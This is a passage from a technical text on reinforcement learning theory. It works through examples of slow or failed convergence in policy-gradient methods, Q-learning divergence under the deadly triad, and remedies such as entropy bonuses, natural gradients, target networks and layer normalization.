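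Mei and colleagues also proved that plain gradient ascent cannot converge faster than a rate of 1/t in the long run. As the best action's probability approaches 1, its advantage and the probabilities of all the other actions shrink towards zero, so every part of the gradient shrinks too.

The same 1/t rate holds for tasks with many states, where c is now the lowest probability of the best action in any state. The bound there also grows with the number of states and with the sixth power of 1/(1 − γ), which is a factor of a million at γ = 0.9. Having many actions is also a problem, because each one starts with such a small probability. In *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, Aouali (2026) studied policies that learn from logged data with up to a million actions. He concluded that the main bottleneck becomes the difficulty of the optimization rather than the accuracy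 of the reward estimates. Learning from logs is a different problem from exact gradient ascent, but the finding suggests that slow optimization is also a problem in practice.

### A trap beside the second-best action

This example uses the same three actions as the previous section, with rewards of 1.0 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.1 for C. This time the agent almost always chooses C at first, so its expected reward starts at only 0.149.

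| Action | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.01 | +0.851 | +0.0085 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.05 | +0.751 | +0.0376 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.94 | −0.049 | −0.0461 |

B's preference rises about 4.4 times as fast as A's, although A has the larger advantage, because B starts out five times as likely. At first both gain probability while C, the worst action, loses it. With a step size of 0.4, B's probability reaches roughly 0.8 after 50 updates, while the probability of A, the best action, is still about 0.02.

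A's probability then starts to fall. Suppose the probabilities of A, B and C have become 0.01, 0.95 and 0.04, which makes the expected reward 0.869. B's reward is still above this average, because C's 4% probability lowers it. B's advantage is 0.031 and its probability is 0.95, so its gradient is 0.029. A's advantage is larger, at 0.131, but its probability is 0.01, so its gradient is 0.0013. B's preference therefore rises over twenty times as fast as A's, and A's probability falls even though A is the best action.

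Researchers call a policy that nearly always takes one action a *corner*. Near the corner for B, A's probability rises only if A is at least (0.9 − 0.1)/(2 × (1.0 − 0.9)) = 4 times as likely as C. If B's reward were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the required ratio would be 44.5, so the trap gets worse as the rewards for A and B get closer. C keeps getting rarer, so A eventually passes the threshold. By then A's probability has dropped to between 0.003 and 0.004, and it recovers slowly because its gradient is proportional to that probability.

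When Mei and colleagues ran this example, gradient ascent needed more than 7,000 updates to escape. They also tried starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, which swap the values for A and B. From there, A's preference rises 5.7 times as fast as B's, and the policy was close to the best one after 100 updates. Mei and Osband (2026) repeated the bad start in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* and also reported more than 7,000 updates for plain gradient ascent.

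The theorem holds in both cases, because the agent eventually finds A. The bound greatly overstates the delay, though. With c = 0.0035, it guarantees a shortfall below 0.01 only after about 41 million updates. The plateau is the bigger problem in practice, because the expected reward stays close to 0.9 for thousands of updates and someone watching it could easily conclude that training had finished.

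### How delay compounds along a chain

A bad start caused the delay in that example, and equal starting probabilities would have avoided it. But equal probabilities don't guarantee fast learning in tasks with many states. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed a task in which exact gradient ascent takes exponential time to converge, even though all actions start equally likely and training starts equally often in every state.

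The core of the task is a chain of states, each with at most three actions. Number the states from the far end, so that states 1 and 2 are the last ones. Leaving out some auxiliary states, the agent has these choices from state 3 onwards:

- stop, and collect a reward of about 0.5;
- pass on to the state before, for no immediate reward;
- take about 0.5 with a small chance of moving two states along instead of stopping.

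In states 1 and 2, one action gives a reward of almost 1 and the other gives a reward of almost −1. The best policy always moves on and then takes the good action at the end.

At the start of training, the agent picks the good and bad actions at the end of the chain equally often, so getting there is worth about 0. Stopping in state 3 for 0.5 is better than passing on, so gradient ascent lowers the probability of passing on, which is the right adjustment given how the agent behaves at the end. Once the agent has learned to collect the final reward, passing on becomes the better choice, but by then its probability in state 3 is tiny and recovers slowly, like the probability of A in the trap. In state 5, the probability of passing on keeps falling until the one in state 3 has recovered.

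Li and colleagues proved that the time each state needs is at least roughly the time for the state two places earlier raised to the power 1.5. If state 1 takes 1,000 updates, and one ignores constant factors, state 3 takes about 32,000, state 5 about 5.6 million and state 7 about 13 billion. The length of the chain is proportional to 1/(1 − γ), and the total number of updates is at least of the order of

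(1/α) × S^(2^(k/(1 − γ)))

where S is the number of states, α the step size and k a constant. Until then the policy's value, averaged over all states, remains more than 0.07 below the best. None of this contradicts the 1/t rate, because c can become extraordinarily small in such a chain.

This is a worst case. Li and colleagues tuned the rewards so that, for as long as possible, stopping looks better than passing on, and they added many extra states to control how often training visits each link. The theorem covers discount factors γ above 0.96 and requires at least a constant times (1 − γ)⁻⁶ states. At γ = 0.96, (1 − γ)⁻⁶ is already 244 million. The result rules out a general guarantee that plain gradient ascent will be reasonably fast, but it gives no reason to expect such delays in a typical task. Still, the ingredients are fairly common: a delayed reward, a safe alternative, and early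 steps that help only once the agent has mastered the later ones.

### Rewarding variety

One remedy, *entropy regularization*, changes what the agent maximizes by adding τ times the policy's entropy to the expected reward. The entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when the policy always takes the same one. This in effect gives each action a bonus of −τ log π(a), which is large for rare actions. With τ = 0.1, an action with probability 0.01 gets a bonus of 0.46 and one with probability 0.95 gets 0.005, so the bonus pushes the policy much more strongly toward the neglected action.

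Mei and colleagues proved that the error then shrinks exponentially, which is eventually far faster than 1/t. This error is measured against the policy that maximizes reward plus bonus, which is not the best policy. It gives each action a probability proportional to e^(r/τ). In the three-action example with τ = 0.1, it chooses A only 73% of the time and B 27%, and earns 0.973 instead of 1. A smaller τ brings it closer to the best policy. At τ = 0.02, it chooses A more than 99% of the time. But in the proof, the number of updates needed to guarantee that A leads grows in proportion to e^(1/τ), which is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1 and 5 × 10²¹ at τ = 0.02. Real runs may be much quicker than this worst-case guarantee, but there is still a conflict between speed and accuracy.

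A compromise is to use the bonus until A is the most likely action and then switch it off. From that point A's probability stays at or above 1/K, so the bad start no longer matters. It is hard to know when to switch, because the switching time in the proof depends on the gap between the two highest rewards, which the agent doesn't know. Mei and colleagues suggest waiting until the policy has almost stopped changing. Agarwal and colleagues analysed a harsher penalty on small probabilities and proved that the number of updates needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the task.

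Entropy bonuses are better known for keeping agents trying new actions, which is why developers worry when entropy falls during language-model training. Here the agent already has the exact gradient, so it has nothing to discover, but the bonus still helps because it keeps the gradient from fading.

### Natural gradients

Another remedy keeps the same objective but changes how the algorithm measures a step. Ordinary gradient ascent measures a step by how far the preferences move, but near a corner even a large change in the preferences barely changes the probabilities. The *natural policy gradient*, which Kakade introduced in 2001, instead uses KL divergence to measure how far the policy moves. For a tabular softmax policy, this removes the factor π(a) that held A back.

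For a single decision, the update adds α times each action's reward to its preference. With α = 0.4, A's preference rises by 0.04 relative to B's at every update, however low A's probability is. From the bad start, A overtakes B after 41 updates and has a probability of about 0.92 after 100, whereas plain gradient ascent needed thousands of updates.

The natural gradient keeps this advantage in tasks with many states. Agarwal and colleagues proved that it gets within ε of the best return in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, regardless of the number of states or actions. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is 20,000 updates. The bound also applies to the chain, where, as Li and colleagues point out, the natural gradient avoids the exponential delay they describe.

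In return, it needs accurate information about every action, including those the agent rarely takes. When the gradients are exact, this information is available without extra work.

### Weighting updates by surprise

The corner for B traps the agent because of C, the action worse than B. When plain gradient ascent lowers the preference for C, it raises the other preferences in proportion to their probabilities. If A, B and C have probabilities of 0.01, 0.95 and 0.04, this raises the preference for B 95 times as much as the preference for A.

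Mei and Osband study a method that weakens the push, called *Delightful Policy Gradient* or DG. It multiplies each action's term in the gradient by a weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−A(a) × surprisal / η))

where A(a) is the action's advantage, the surprisal is −log π(a), and η is a temperature that the designer sets. Rare actions that beat the average get a weight close to 1, and rare actions that fall short of it get a weight close to 0. At the probabilities above and η = 1, the weights are 0.65 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.08 for C.

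As η approaches zero, the weights of all actions with negative advantages vanish, so C's term disappears and A's preference rises more than four times as fast as B's. At η = 1, C still has enough weight to make B's preference rise faster than A's at this point. But that weight keeps falling as C becomes rarer, and closer to the corner A's preference rises faster than B's, provided A is not too rare itself. If the weight depended only on the advantage and not on the surprisal, it would not shrink as C became rarer, and the trap would remain.

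For the zero-temperature version and a single decision, Mei and Osband prove a bound on how long the policy can stay near a wrong corner before A catches up or the policy leaves the neighbourhood:

time ≤ (4K / (Δε₀)) × log(π₀(B) / π₀(A))

Here Δ is the difference in reward between A and B, π₀ is the starting policy, and ε₀ = 1 − π₀(B) is its distance from the corner. The bound is logarithmic in the initial probability ratio, but it also contains the factor 1/ε₀, so starting ten times closer to the corner makes it at least ten times larger.

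Mei and Osband also contrast the escape bound with the exponential delay that Li and colleagues found. The comparison is loose, because the exponential delay arises along a chain of states while the escape bound concerns a single decision. For tabular tasks with many states, Mei and Osband prove that DG converges to the best policy at an eventual rate of 1/t, but the theorem does not bound how long the early delay can last.

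On the three-action example, they report that DG escapes orders of magnitude faster than plain gradient ascent. When they reduced the gap between the two best rewards from 0.5 to 0.01, plain gradient ascent's escape time grew faster than 1/gap, while DG's grew almost in proportion to 1/gap.

When states share weights, the method's strength can become a fault, as Mei and Osband's own example shows. An agent is equally likely to be in either of two states. A risky action earns 10 in one and −100 in the other, while the alternative earns 0 in both. A single weight sets the probability p of the risky action in both states, so the expected reward is −45p and the best choice is p = 0. Plain gradient ascent reaches this optimum. The zero-temperature version leaves out the risky action's negative advantage in the bad state and settles at p = 1/11, where it loses about 4.1 per attempt. At η = 1, DG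 settles at p of about 0.116, which is slightly worse.

They then tested DG on a neural network trained to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The network received a reward of 1 for naming the right digit and 0 otherwise. To create a corner, they first trained it to give the same wrong digit for every image, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then trained it with rewards for another 10,000 steps. DG's final error was about the same however long the bad training had lasted, while plain policy gradient's error rose steadily as the bad training got longer. They ran each setting 100 times, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But every image is a separate decision with an immediate reward, so the test is weak evidence about tasks with long delays.

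### When the agent has to sample

A real agent sees only the reward for the action it takes and has to estimate the rewards for the others. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that having to estimate these rewards can reverse the ranking of the methods.

For the natural gradient, the agent estimates an action's reward as r(a)/π(a) if it took the action and 0 if it did not. These estimates are correct on average. But when all the rewards are positive, each update raises the preference for whichever action the agent took, good or bad. From the bad start, drawing B once adds 0.4 × 0.9/0.05 = 7.2 to its preference. B's probability jumps from 0.05 to about 0.99, and A's falls to 0.00015.

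An agent can lock onto a wrong action even when all actions start with equal probability. Each draw of B makes the next one more likely. If the agent draws B first, B's probability rises from 0.33 to 0.60, and a second draw raises it to 0.73. Multiplying the probabilities over an endless sequence of B's gives about 0.08, so in roughly one run in thirteen the agent would never try anything else. The total risk of ending on a wrong action is higher, because the agent can also lock onto B or C after trying a mix of actions at first.

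Mei and colleagues measure this behaviour with the *committal rate*, which describes how quickly the combined probability of all other actions would fall if the agent drew the same action at every step. If that probability falls like 1/t^α, the committal rate is α. When α is greater than 1 for some inferior action, the probabilities of drawing a different action at each step add up to a finite total, so the agent has a real chance of never drawing one. The natural gradient's rate is infinite, because the probability of the other actions falls exponentially. Plain policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1, which is just slow enough to make an endless run of one inferior action impossible. Mei and colleagues proved that the expected shortfall of plain policy gradient goes to zero at least as fast as 1/√t.

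The slowness that made plain gradient ascent look bad is thus also a safeguard. Mei and colleagues show that any method that commits equally fast to the best action and to some inferior one, and meets a further mild condition, can be certain to find the best policy or have a chance of converging faster than 1/t, but not both. This remains true if the method draws a fixed number of actions per update instead of one.

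A method that could tell good actions from bad could avoid the conflict. Suppose the algorithm subtracts a baseline of 0.95 from the rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Drawing A then raises the agent's preference for A, while drawing B or C lowers its preference for the action drawn, and the natural gradient is certain to find A. In the previous section the baseline only reduced noise, but here it determines whether the agent can get stuck. However, choosing a baseline between the best and second-best rewards requires knowing roughly what they are.

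The practical alternative is to train several agents and keep the best. If each run had a 20% chance of failing, five independent runs would all fail only about once in 3,000 attempts. Mei and colleagues also suggest that the committal rate explains why methods such as PPO can give very different results from different random seeds. This is plausible, since the natural gradient is a prototype for PPO, but it extrapolates from proofs that use the natural gradient itself and rewards without noise. PPO clips its updates and usually has a learned critic.

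### From tables to neural networks

All the guarantees so far assume a separate preference for each action in each state. A network can't set these preferences independently, and a small example shows what can go wrong. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, describe an agent that can be on the left or on the right. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step it stays on the left, no penalty for staying on the right, and a penalty of 2 for crossing over. With γ = 0.9, staying on the left forever gives a total discounted penalty of 10, so the agent should cross once and remain on the right.

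Now let a single weight θ set the probability of choosing "right" in both places. The best policy is available at θ = 1. But if θ starts near 0, an agent that crosses to the right will almost certainly cross straight back, at a cost of 2 each time. One excursion raises the total cost from 10 to 11.9, so even an exact gradient based on correct costs pushes θ down to 0, where it stays.

With separate preferences the agent would escape. It would first learn to stay on the right whenever it was there, which would then make crossing worthwhile. The single weight cannot represent this intermediate policy of going left on the left and right on the right. Bhandari and Russo build on this observation to show that, under some technical conditions, gradient ascent has no bad stopping points if the policy class meets two requirements. First, changing any policy in the class to choose, in every state,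 the action that looks best according to that policy's values always produces another policy in the class. Second, each of these one-step choices is itself free of false optima. A complete table meets both requirements. If a class comes close to meeting them, Bhandari and Russo can still limit how bad a stopping point can be.

A large network can represent far more policies than one weight can, so it may come close, though this is harder to prove. Bhandari and Russo mention a proof by Wang and colleagues that certain actor-critic methods with two-layer networks converge. These networks are so wide that they behave almost like models whose outputs depend linearly on the weights. The proof doesn't extend to an ordinary deep network, in which the layers can change substantially during training.

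Agarwal and colleagues instead accept that the policy class may not contain the best policy. For the natural gradient, their bound on the remaining shortfall has two parts. The first shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of updates. The second comes from errors in estimating the values of actions, and more updates do not remove it. More data reduces the errors due to chance, but not those that arise because the model cannot represent the true values.

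The remaining shortfall can be large. Ignoring constants, its bound is the square root of D × e/(1 − γ)³, where e is the average squared error of the best available fit and D measures how much more often the best policy visits some state than training starts there. If γ = 0.9, D = 10 and e is only 0.0001, the bound allows a shortfall of 1, when the highest possible return is 10. An agent whose value estimate is typically wrong by only 0.01 may therefore lose a tenth of the achievable return, however long training continues.

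## Value estimates learned from other estimates

If small errors in value estimates can do that much harm, it matters whether training removes them. It isn't obvious that Q-learning does, because each target contains another estimate that may also be wrong. Q-learning still arrives at the right values when each estimate is stored separately in a table, but when the estimates share weights, the same update can make them grow without limit, even in a task where every reward is zero.

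### Why a table converges

The discount factor γ shrinks errors. Suppose no estimate in the table is wrong by more than 1. The highest estimate in any state is also wrong by at most 1, and the target multiplies it by γ. With γ = 0.9, the targets are on average wrong by at most 0.9. Once every entry has moved to its target, the next round of targets is wrong by at most 0.81, and after 44 rounds the largest error is below 0.01.

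Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the estimates converge with probability 1 to the true values of the best policy. The proof requires that rewards are bounded and that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes for each entry must also add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions and make the entry a plain average of its targets. Step sizes of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on shrink too fast, so the initial guess would keep 29% of the weight forever. If the step sizes stayed constant, chance variation in the rewards would keep moving the entry up and down.

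The proof uses a card game. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and step size of one of the agent's moves, and the cards are stacked in order on top of the initial estimates. To play an action in some state, the player searches down the deck for a card with that state and action, and accepts it with a probability equal to its step size. The player then receives the accepted card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards below it. Watkins and Dayan showed that Q-learning's estimates are exactly the best achievable values in this game. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and transitions approach the real ones, so the estimates approach the real values.

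The theorem assumes a look-up table, in which changing one entry doesn't change the others. A neural network breaks this assumption because its estimates share weights.

### An update that follows no gradient

Q-learning and the critic's update in actor-critic methods are both forms of *temporal-difference learning*, which corrects an estimate using the reward and the estimate for the next state. The update looks like gradient descent on the squared error, ½(target − prediction)². But the target depends on the weights too, so true gradient descent would change them by

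α × error × (∇prediction − ∇target)

The usual update treats the target as a constant and omits ∇target, so it is called a *semi-gradient* update. Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* that PPO's critic also uses this update.

When the corridor robot moves from cell 2 to cell 3, the estimate for cell 2 should be updated using the estimate for cell 3, because cell 3 is closer to the reward. The full gradient would also pull the estimate for cell 3 towards the one for cell 2, so the update leaves out that part.

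However, these updates are not the gradient of any objective, as Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) point out in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*. In the corridor, let v₂ and v₃ be separate estimates for cells 2 and 3 under the policy that always goes right. Their updates are proportional to 0.9v₃ − v₂ and 1 − v₃. Raising v₃ by 0.1 raises the update of v₂ by 0.09, but raising v₂ doesn't change the update of v₃. If both updates were slopes of a single function, these two effects would be equal, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The estimates still converge here, but the usual guarantee of gradient descent, that a small enough step lowers the error, does not apply.

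### One weight, two states

In *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy discuss cases in which such updates diverge. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) use one of these examples, which has two states, to explain the problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*. State 1 leads to state 2 and all rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. A single weight w gives state 1 the estimate w and state 2 the estimate 2w, so both estimates are exactly right when w is 0.

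Suppose the algorithm updates only state 1, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1:

1. The prediction is w.
2. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w.
3. The error is 1.8w − w = 0.8w.
4. The new weight is w + 0.1 × 0.8w = 1.08w.

Each update multiplies w by 1.08. If w starts at 1, it reaches about 2,200 after 100 updates, and the estimate for state 2 is then about 4,400. Each update also moves the target, as it did with the single-weight network in the corridor, and here the target moves 1.8 times as far as the prediction. Smaller steps only delay the growth. Shrinking the steps over time, as Watkins and Dayan require, doesn't stop it either, because w grows without limit whenever the step sizes add up to infinity.

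Updates to state 2 would counteract this. Suppose an agent that reaches state 2 stays there. The prediction for state 2 is 2w and its target is 1.8w, so the error is −0.2w. The prediction changes by 2 for each unit of w, so each update multiplies w by 0.96. Updating each state once still increases w by a factor of 1.037. But an agent that learned from its own path would update state 2 many times for each update of state 1. Ten updates of state 2 and one of state 1 together multiply w by 0.72, so w shrinks towards zero as this pattern repeats.

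Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved a general version of this for *linear* estimators, which compute a weighted sum of fixed features of the state. If the agent evaluates a policy by following it, and the step sizes shrink suitably, the weights converge. The final error is at most (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the features allow, where λ again controls how much the method relies on later rewards instead of estimates. At γ = 0.9, this factor is 10 for λ = 0 and 1.9 for λ = 0.9.

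### The deadly triad

The two-state example combines three ingredients, which Sutton and Barto named the *deadly triad* in their 2018 textbook:

- function approximation, in which states share weights;
- bootstrapping, in which targets contain other estimates;
- off-policy learning, in which the data come from a different policy than the one the agent is learning about.

Removing any one of them fixes the problem in this example. If the two states have separate entries, updating one state's estimate doesn't change the other's. Without bootstrapping, the target for state 1 is the actual return, which is zero, so each update multiplies w by 0.9. Learning from the agent's own path also makes w shrink.

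Baird published a well-known example of the triad in 1995. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it, five outer states all lead to a sixth, the algorithm samples all six equally often, and the weights of a linear estimator grow without bound. A close variant diverges even when the algorithm computes every expected update exactly, so random noise is not the cause. Two parts of the triad can be enough for divergence, although the survey says that any two are safe together. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also report a nonlinear estimator that diverges while learning from the agent's own path. They call it somewhat contrived and leave open whether the same could happen with an ordinary neural network.

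DQN has all three ingredients. Its target is calculated as if the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, but its training data include exploratory actions and, through experience replay, actions chosen by older policies. Yet DQN learned to play many Atari games. To find out why, van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants of it three times on each of 57 games. With rewards limited to between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no true value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so any larger estimate must be wrong. They called such estimates *soft divergence*.

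Estimates often climbed past a million but typically came back below 100, and no run diverged without limit. The two-state example behaves similarly if we add a second adjustable weight u and make the estimates w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). The estimates grow at first and then return to zero.

Soft divergence was still common. It affected 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, and its frequency depended on each part of the triad:

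| Change | Update rule | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Using 10 real rewards before bootstrapping instead of 1 | Q-learning | 94% → 21% |
| Replaying moves with large errors more often | Q-learning | 52% → 77% |
| Replaying moves with large errors more often | Double Q-learning | 2% → 23% |
| Using a larger network | Q-learning | 53% → 67% |

Van Hasselt and colleagues expected larger networks to be more stable, because they can treat states more separately, as a table does. The larger networks were less stable with plain Q-learning but still played better. Runs with impossible estimates generally scored worse, although some played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000. An agent can still choose good actions when its estimates are inflated, as long as they are in roughly the right order.

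### Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates

Q-learning tends to overestimate values, for a reason separate from the triad. Its target uses the highest estimate in the next state, and an estimate may be highest because its error happens to be positive.

Suppose action A is worth 0.5 and action B is worth 0.4, and each estimate is too high or too low by 0.15, with equal probability. There are four equally likely cases:

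| Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Highest estimate | True value of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.55 | 0.475 |

Each estimate is right on average, but the highest averages 0.55, although the best action is worth only 0.5. Bootstrapping passes this excess of 0.05 to earlier states. If every state in a long task added the same excess, the action values would end up too high by 0.45 at γ = 0.9. In a table, the noise averages out as the step sizes shrink, which is why Watkins and Dayan's theorem still holds. A network's errors may not average out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) found that DQN substantially overestimated values in some Atari games.

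*Double Q-learning* keeps two sets of estimates, using one to choose the action and the other to evaluate it. If their errors are independent, an overestimate in the first set doesn't inflate the evaluation. In the example, the evaluation averages 0.475, the true value of the chosen action. This is slightly below 0.5, so double Q-learning can underestimate.

*Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that double Q-learning converges under the same conditions as Q-learning when values are stored in a table. The common deep version, Double DQN, lacks this guarantee. It chooses an action with the current network and evaluates it with the frozen copy that DQN already uses for its targets. The copy is an earlier version of the same network and tends to share its errors, so this removes only part of the overestimation bias. In the Atari experiments of van Hasselt and colleagues, about 10% of Double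 DQN runs showed soft divergence. When they reversed the roles, so that the frozen copy chose the action and the current network evaluated it, 33% did. Correcting overestimation therefore reduced divergence, and calculating targets with a frozen network reduced it further.

### What a frozen target can and cannot repair

In the two-state example, a frozen copy, or *target network*, only slows the divergence. If w starts at 1, the frozen target for state 1 is 1.8. After 100 updates, w is almost exactly 1.8, instead of the 2,200 it reaches without a frozen copy. But the algorithm then refreshes the copy, and the target becomes 3.24. w keeps growing by a factor of 1.8 with each round of 100 updates and passes 2,200 after 14 rounds. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the general point that a target network steadies the path of the estimates but does not change where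 they are heading.

Convergence proofs therefore need additional constraints. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) adds a penalty on large weights and limits how far the target can move, and proves convergence for several off-policy methods with linear estimators. A penalty also makes the weight converge in the two-state example. If each round minimizes (1.8w_old − w)² + w², the new weight is 0.9w_old, which shrinks towards zero. Zero is the correct weight in this example, but in other tasks the penalty pulls the estimates away from the true values.

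*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) proves convergence without a penalty, again for linear estimators, provided that the copy is refreshed rarely enough and the task and features meet certain mathematical conditions. The two-state example cannot meet any such conditions, because each refresh multiplies w by nearly 1.8 however long the algorithm waits. These guarantees do not cover DQN, whose features change during training. The evidence that target networks help DQN is experimental.

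### Putting the missing gradient back

Baird's own remedy was to follow the full gradient of the squared error. In the two-state example the error is 0.8w, so each full-gradient step multiplies w by 1 − 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.936. After 100 updates, w has fallen to about 0.1% of its starting value.

Minimizing the squared average error is harder when the next state is random, because the gradient is a product of two averages, and estimating it without bias takes two independent next states from the same starting point. An agent outside a simulator usually sees only one. A small error also doesn't prove that the values are accurate. If every estimate is too high by 10 and γ = 0.99, prediction and target differ by only 0.1. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) reviews further problems with this approach, including slow convergence.

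*Gradient temporal-difference* methods avoid the need for two next states by training a second estimator, h, to predict the average error in each state. One version, called TDC, changes the weights in proportion to

error × ∇v(s) − γ h(s) ∇v(s′)

where v is the value estimate. In the two-state example, the first term is 0.8w, the usual update. If h is accurate, the correction is 0.9 × 0.8w × 2 = 1.44w. The total is −0.64w, so w shrinks.

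These methods are proven to converge with linear estimators, even on off-policy data, but they can be slow. *Baird Counterexample is Solved* (Yao, 2023) notes that they do not diverge on Baird's example but still take very long to reach the answer. Elelimy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that TDC had no convergence proof for neural networks. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) has since offered an analysis for a two-layer network that evaluates a fixed policy, but it does not cover deeper networks or policies that change as the agent learns.

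Elelimy and colleagues tested the idea in deep networks by giving PPO a critic with gradient corrections. Over 30 runs per task, this version clearly beat standard PPO on two simulated robot tasks and performed about the same on two others. They tuned the new method's settings but used common defaults for PPO, which may explain part of the difference. A related version of Q-learning beat both competitors on all five games in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. This comparison is more convincing because the researchers tuned one of the competitors in the same way. The best results came from a version that also pulls h towards zero, but they had not proved that this version converges with neural networks.

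### Normalizing the network

Another approach keeps the semi-gradient update and changes the network. *Layer normalization* shifts and rescales the outputs of a layer so that, for every input, they have the same average and nearly the same spread. The two-state example shows why limiting the features helps. If f is the feature of the updated state and f′ that of the next state, the update is proportional to

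w × (γff′ − f²)

With γ = 0.9, f = 1 and f′ = 2, the bracket is 0.8. If no feature can exceed 1, the bracket is at most γ²/4, or about 0.2. A fairly weak penalty on w is then enough to make w shrink instead of grow, whichever states the algorithm updates.

Gallici and colleagues proved a version of this for neural networks. Temporal-difference learning converges, even with off-policy data and no target network, if the network uses layer normalization, is wide enough, and has a suitable penalty on its weights. The theorem does not specify a sufficient width, and it assumes shrinking step sizes. It guarantees only that the estimates settle at a point where the average update is zero, and they can still be wrong there.

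In their experiments, layer normalization with a small penalty stabilized Baird's example, and most of the effect came from normalization. They left out the penalty in all other experiments, so the theorem does not strictly cover those results. Their algorithm, *PQN*, runs Q-learning with normalization on many copies of the game in parallel, without a target network or a large store of past moves. On Atari it matched the median score of Rainbow, a much more elaborate descendant of DQN, in roughly a fiftieth of the time, though it used somewhat more game frames.

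*Batch normalization*, which rescales each feature using its average and spread across a batch of examples, has a more mixed record. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) describes CrossQ, an algorithm that used it to replace target networks and learned from substantially less data than its predecessor. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) found that whether the critic's normalization was in training or evaluation mode at one step of the algorithm determined whether the agent beat the unnormalized baseline or did much worse. Gallici and colleagues found that batch normalization lowered scores on Atari but raised them in Craftax, a survival game. These results are all empirical, and none is backed by a proof of convergence.

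PQN reached human-level scores in 40 of 57 Atari games. It fell short mainly in games where rewards are hard to find, which Gallici and colleagues attribute to its simple exploration method of occasionally picking a random action.

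## Actions the agent never tries

An agent that mostly follows its current estimates, as PQN does, has little chance of finding a reward that those estimates don't already lead to. Supervised learning avoids this because the training examples stay the same however badly the model performs. A reinforcement learning agent generates its own examples by acting, so a poor policy also produces poor data. If the best action in some state has probability 0.001, the agent takes it about once in a thousand visits, and until it first does, it has no evidence that the action is good.

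Updates for other actions or other states can still raise the probability of an untried action. But these indirect changes don't depend on how good the untried action is.

### Sparse and deceptive rewards

Rewards are *sparse* when almost every attempt earns the same amount, usually nothing. Suppose a robot has to pass through 20 rooms, each with two doors. One door leads onward and the other ends the attempt. The only reward is 1 for leaving the last room. A robot that picks doors at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Until it first succeeds, every attempt earns 0, whether it ends in the first room or the twentieth, so the robot can't tell from the rewards which attempts came closer.

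*Deceptive* rewards are easy to find, but the early gains lead away from the best policy. Suppose a weak charger replaces the stairwell at the left end of the corridor, and entering it earns 0.6 and ends the episode. The robot starts in cell 1 and tosses a coin in every cell to choose its direction, with γ = 0.9. Moving left from cell 1 earns 0.6, while moving right earns only 0.54 on average, because the robot then keeps tossing coins and often turns back. The updates therefore favour "left", although always going right would earn 0.81. The robot would have to practise in cells 2 and 3 to discover this, but every update towards "left" makes it visit them less often.

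Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) constructed a case of this kind for language models in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. Before reinforcement learning, their model gives the best answer at least one time in six, so 25 samples would include it about 99% of the time. Gradient ascent then raises the expected reward at every step, but in the first phase it also makes the best answer extremely rare. They call this *coverage collapse*. If the aim is to get within ε of the best reward, the number of samples needed to see the best answer once grows to roughly e^(k/√ε) for some constant k, so cutting ε to a quarter roughly doubles the exponent.

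As in the corner trap described earlier, the proof uses exact gradients and a separate preference for each answer, so neither unlucky samples nor shared weights cause the collapse. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent it, because the penalty has to be weak enough to let the model reach the best policy, and a penalty that weak has little effect until the best answer has become very rare. This is a constructed worst case, and it doesn't show how often such collapses happen in practice.

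### Sixteen wrong answers

Suppose a language model solves a problem with probability 0.001, and GRPO samples 16 answers. The chance that all of them fail is 0.999¹⁶, or about 98.4%. When they all fail, every advantage is zero, so the computation used to generate them contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

About one group in 63 contains a correct answer. If there is exactly one, its advantage is 3.87, which pushes the model strongly towards that answer. But the model may see each problem only a few times during training, and it would need 693 samples for an even chance of at least one correct answer. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the problems a model could learn most from are therefore the least likely to provide a signal.

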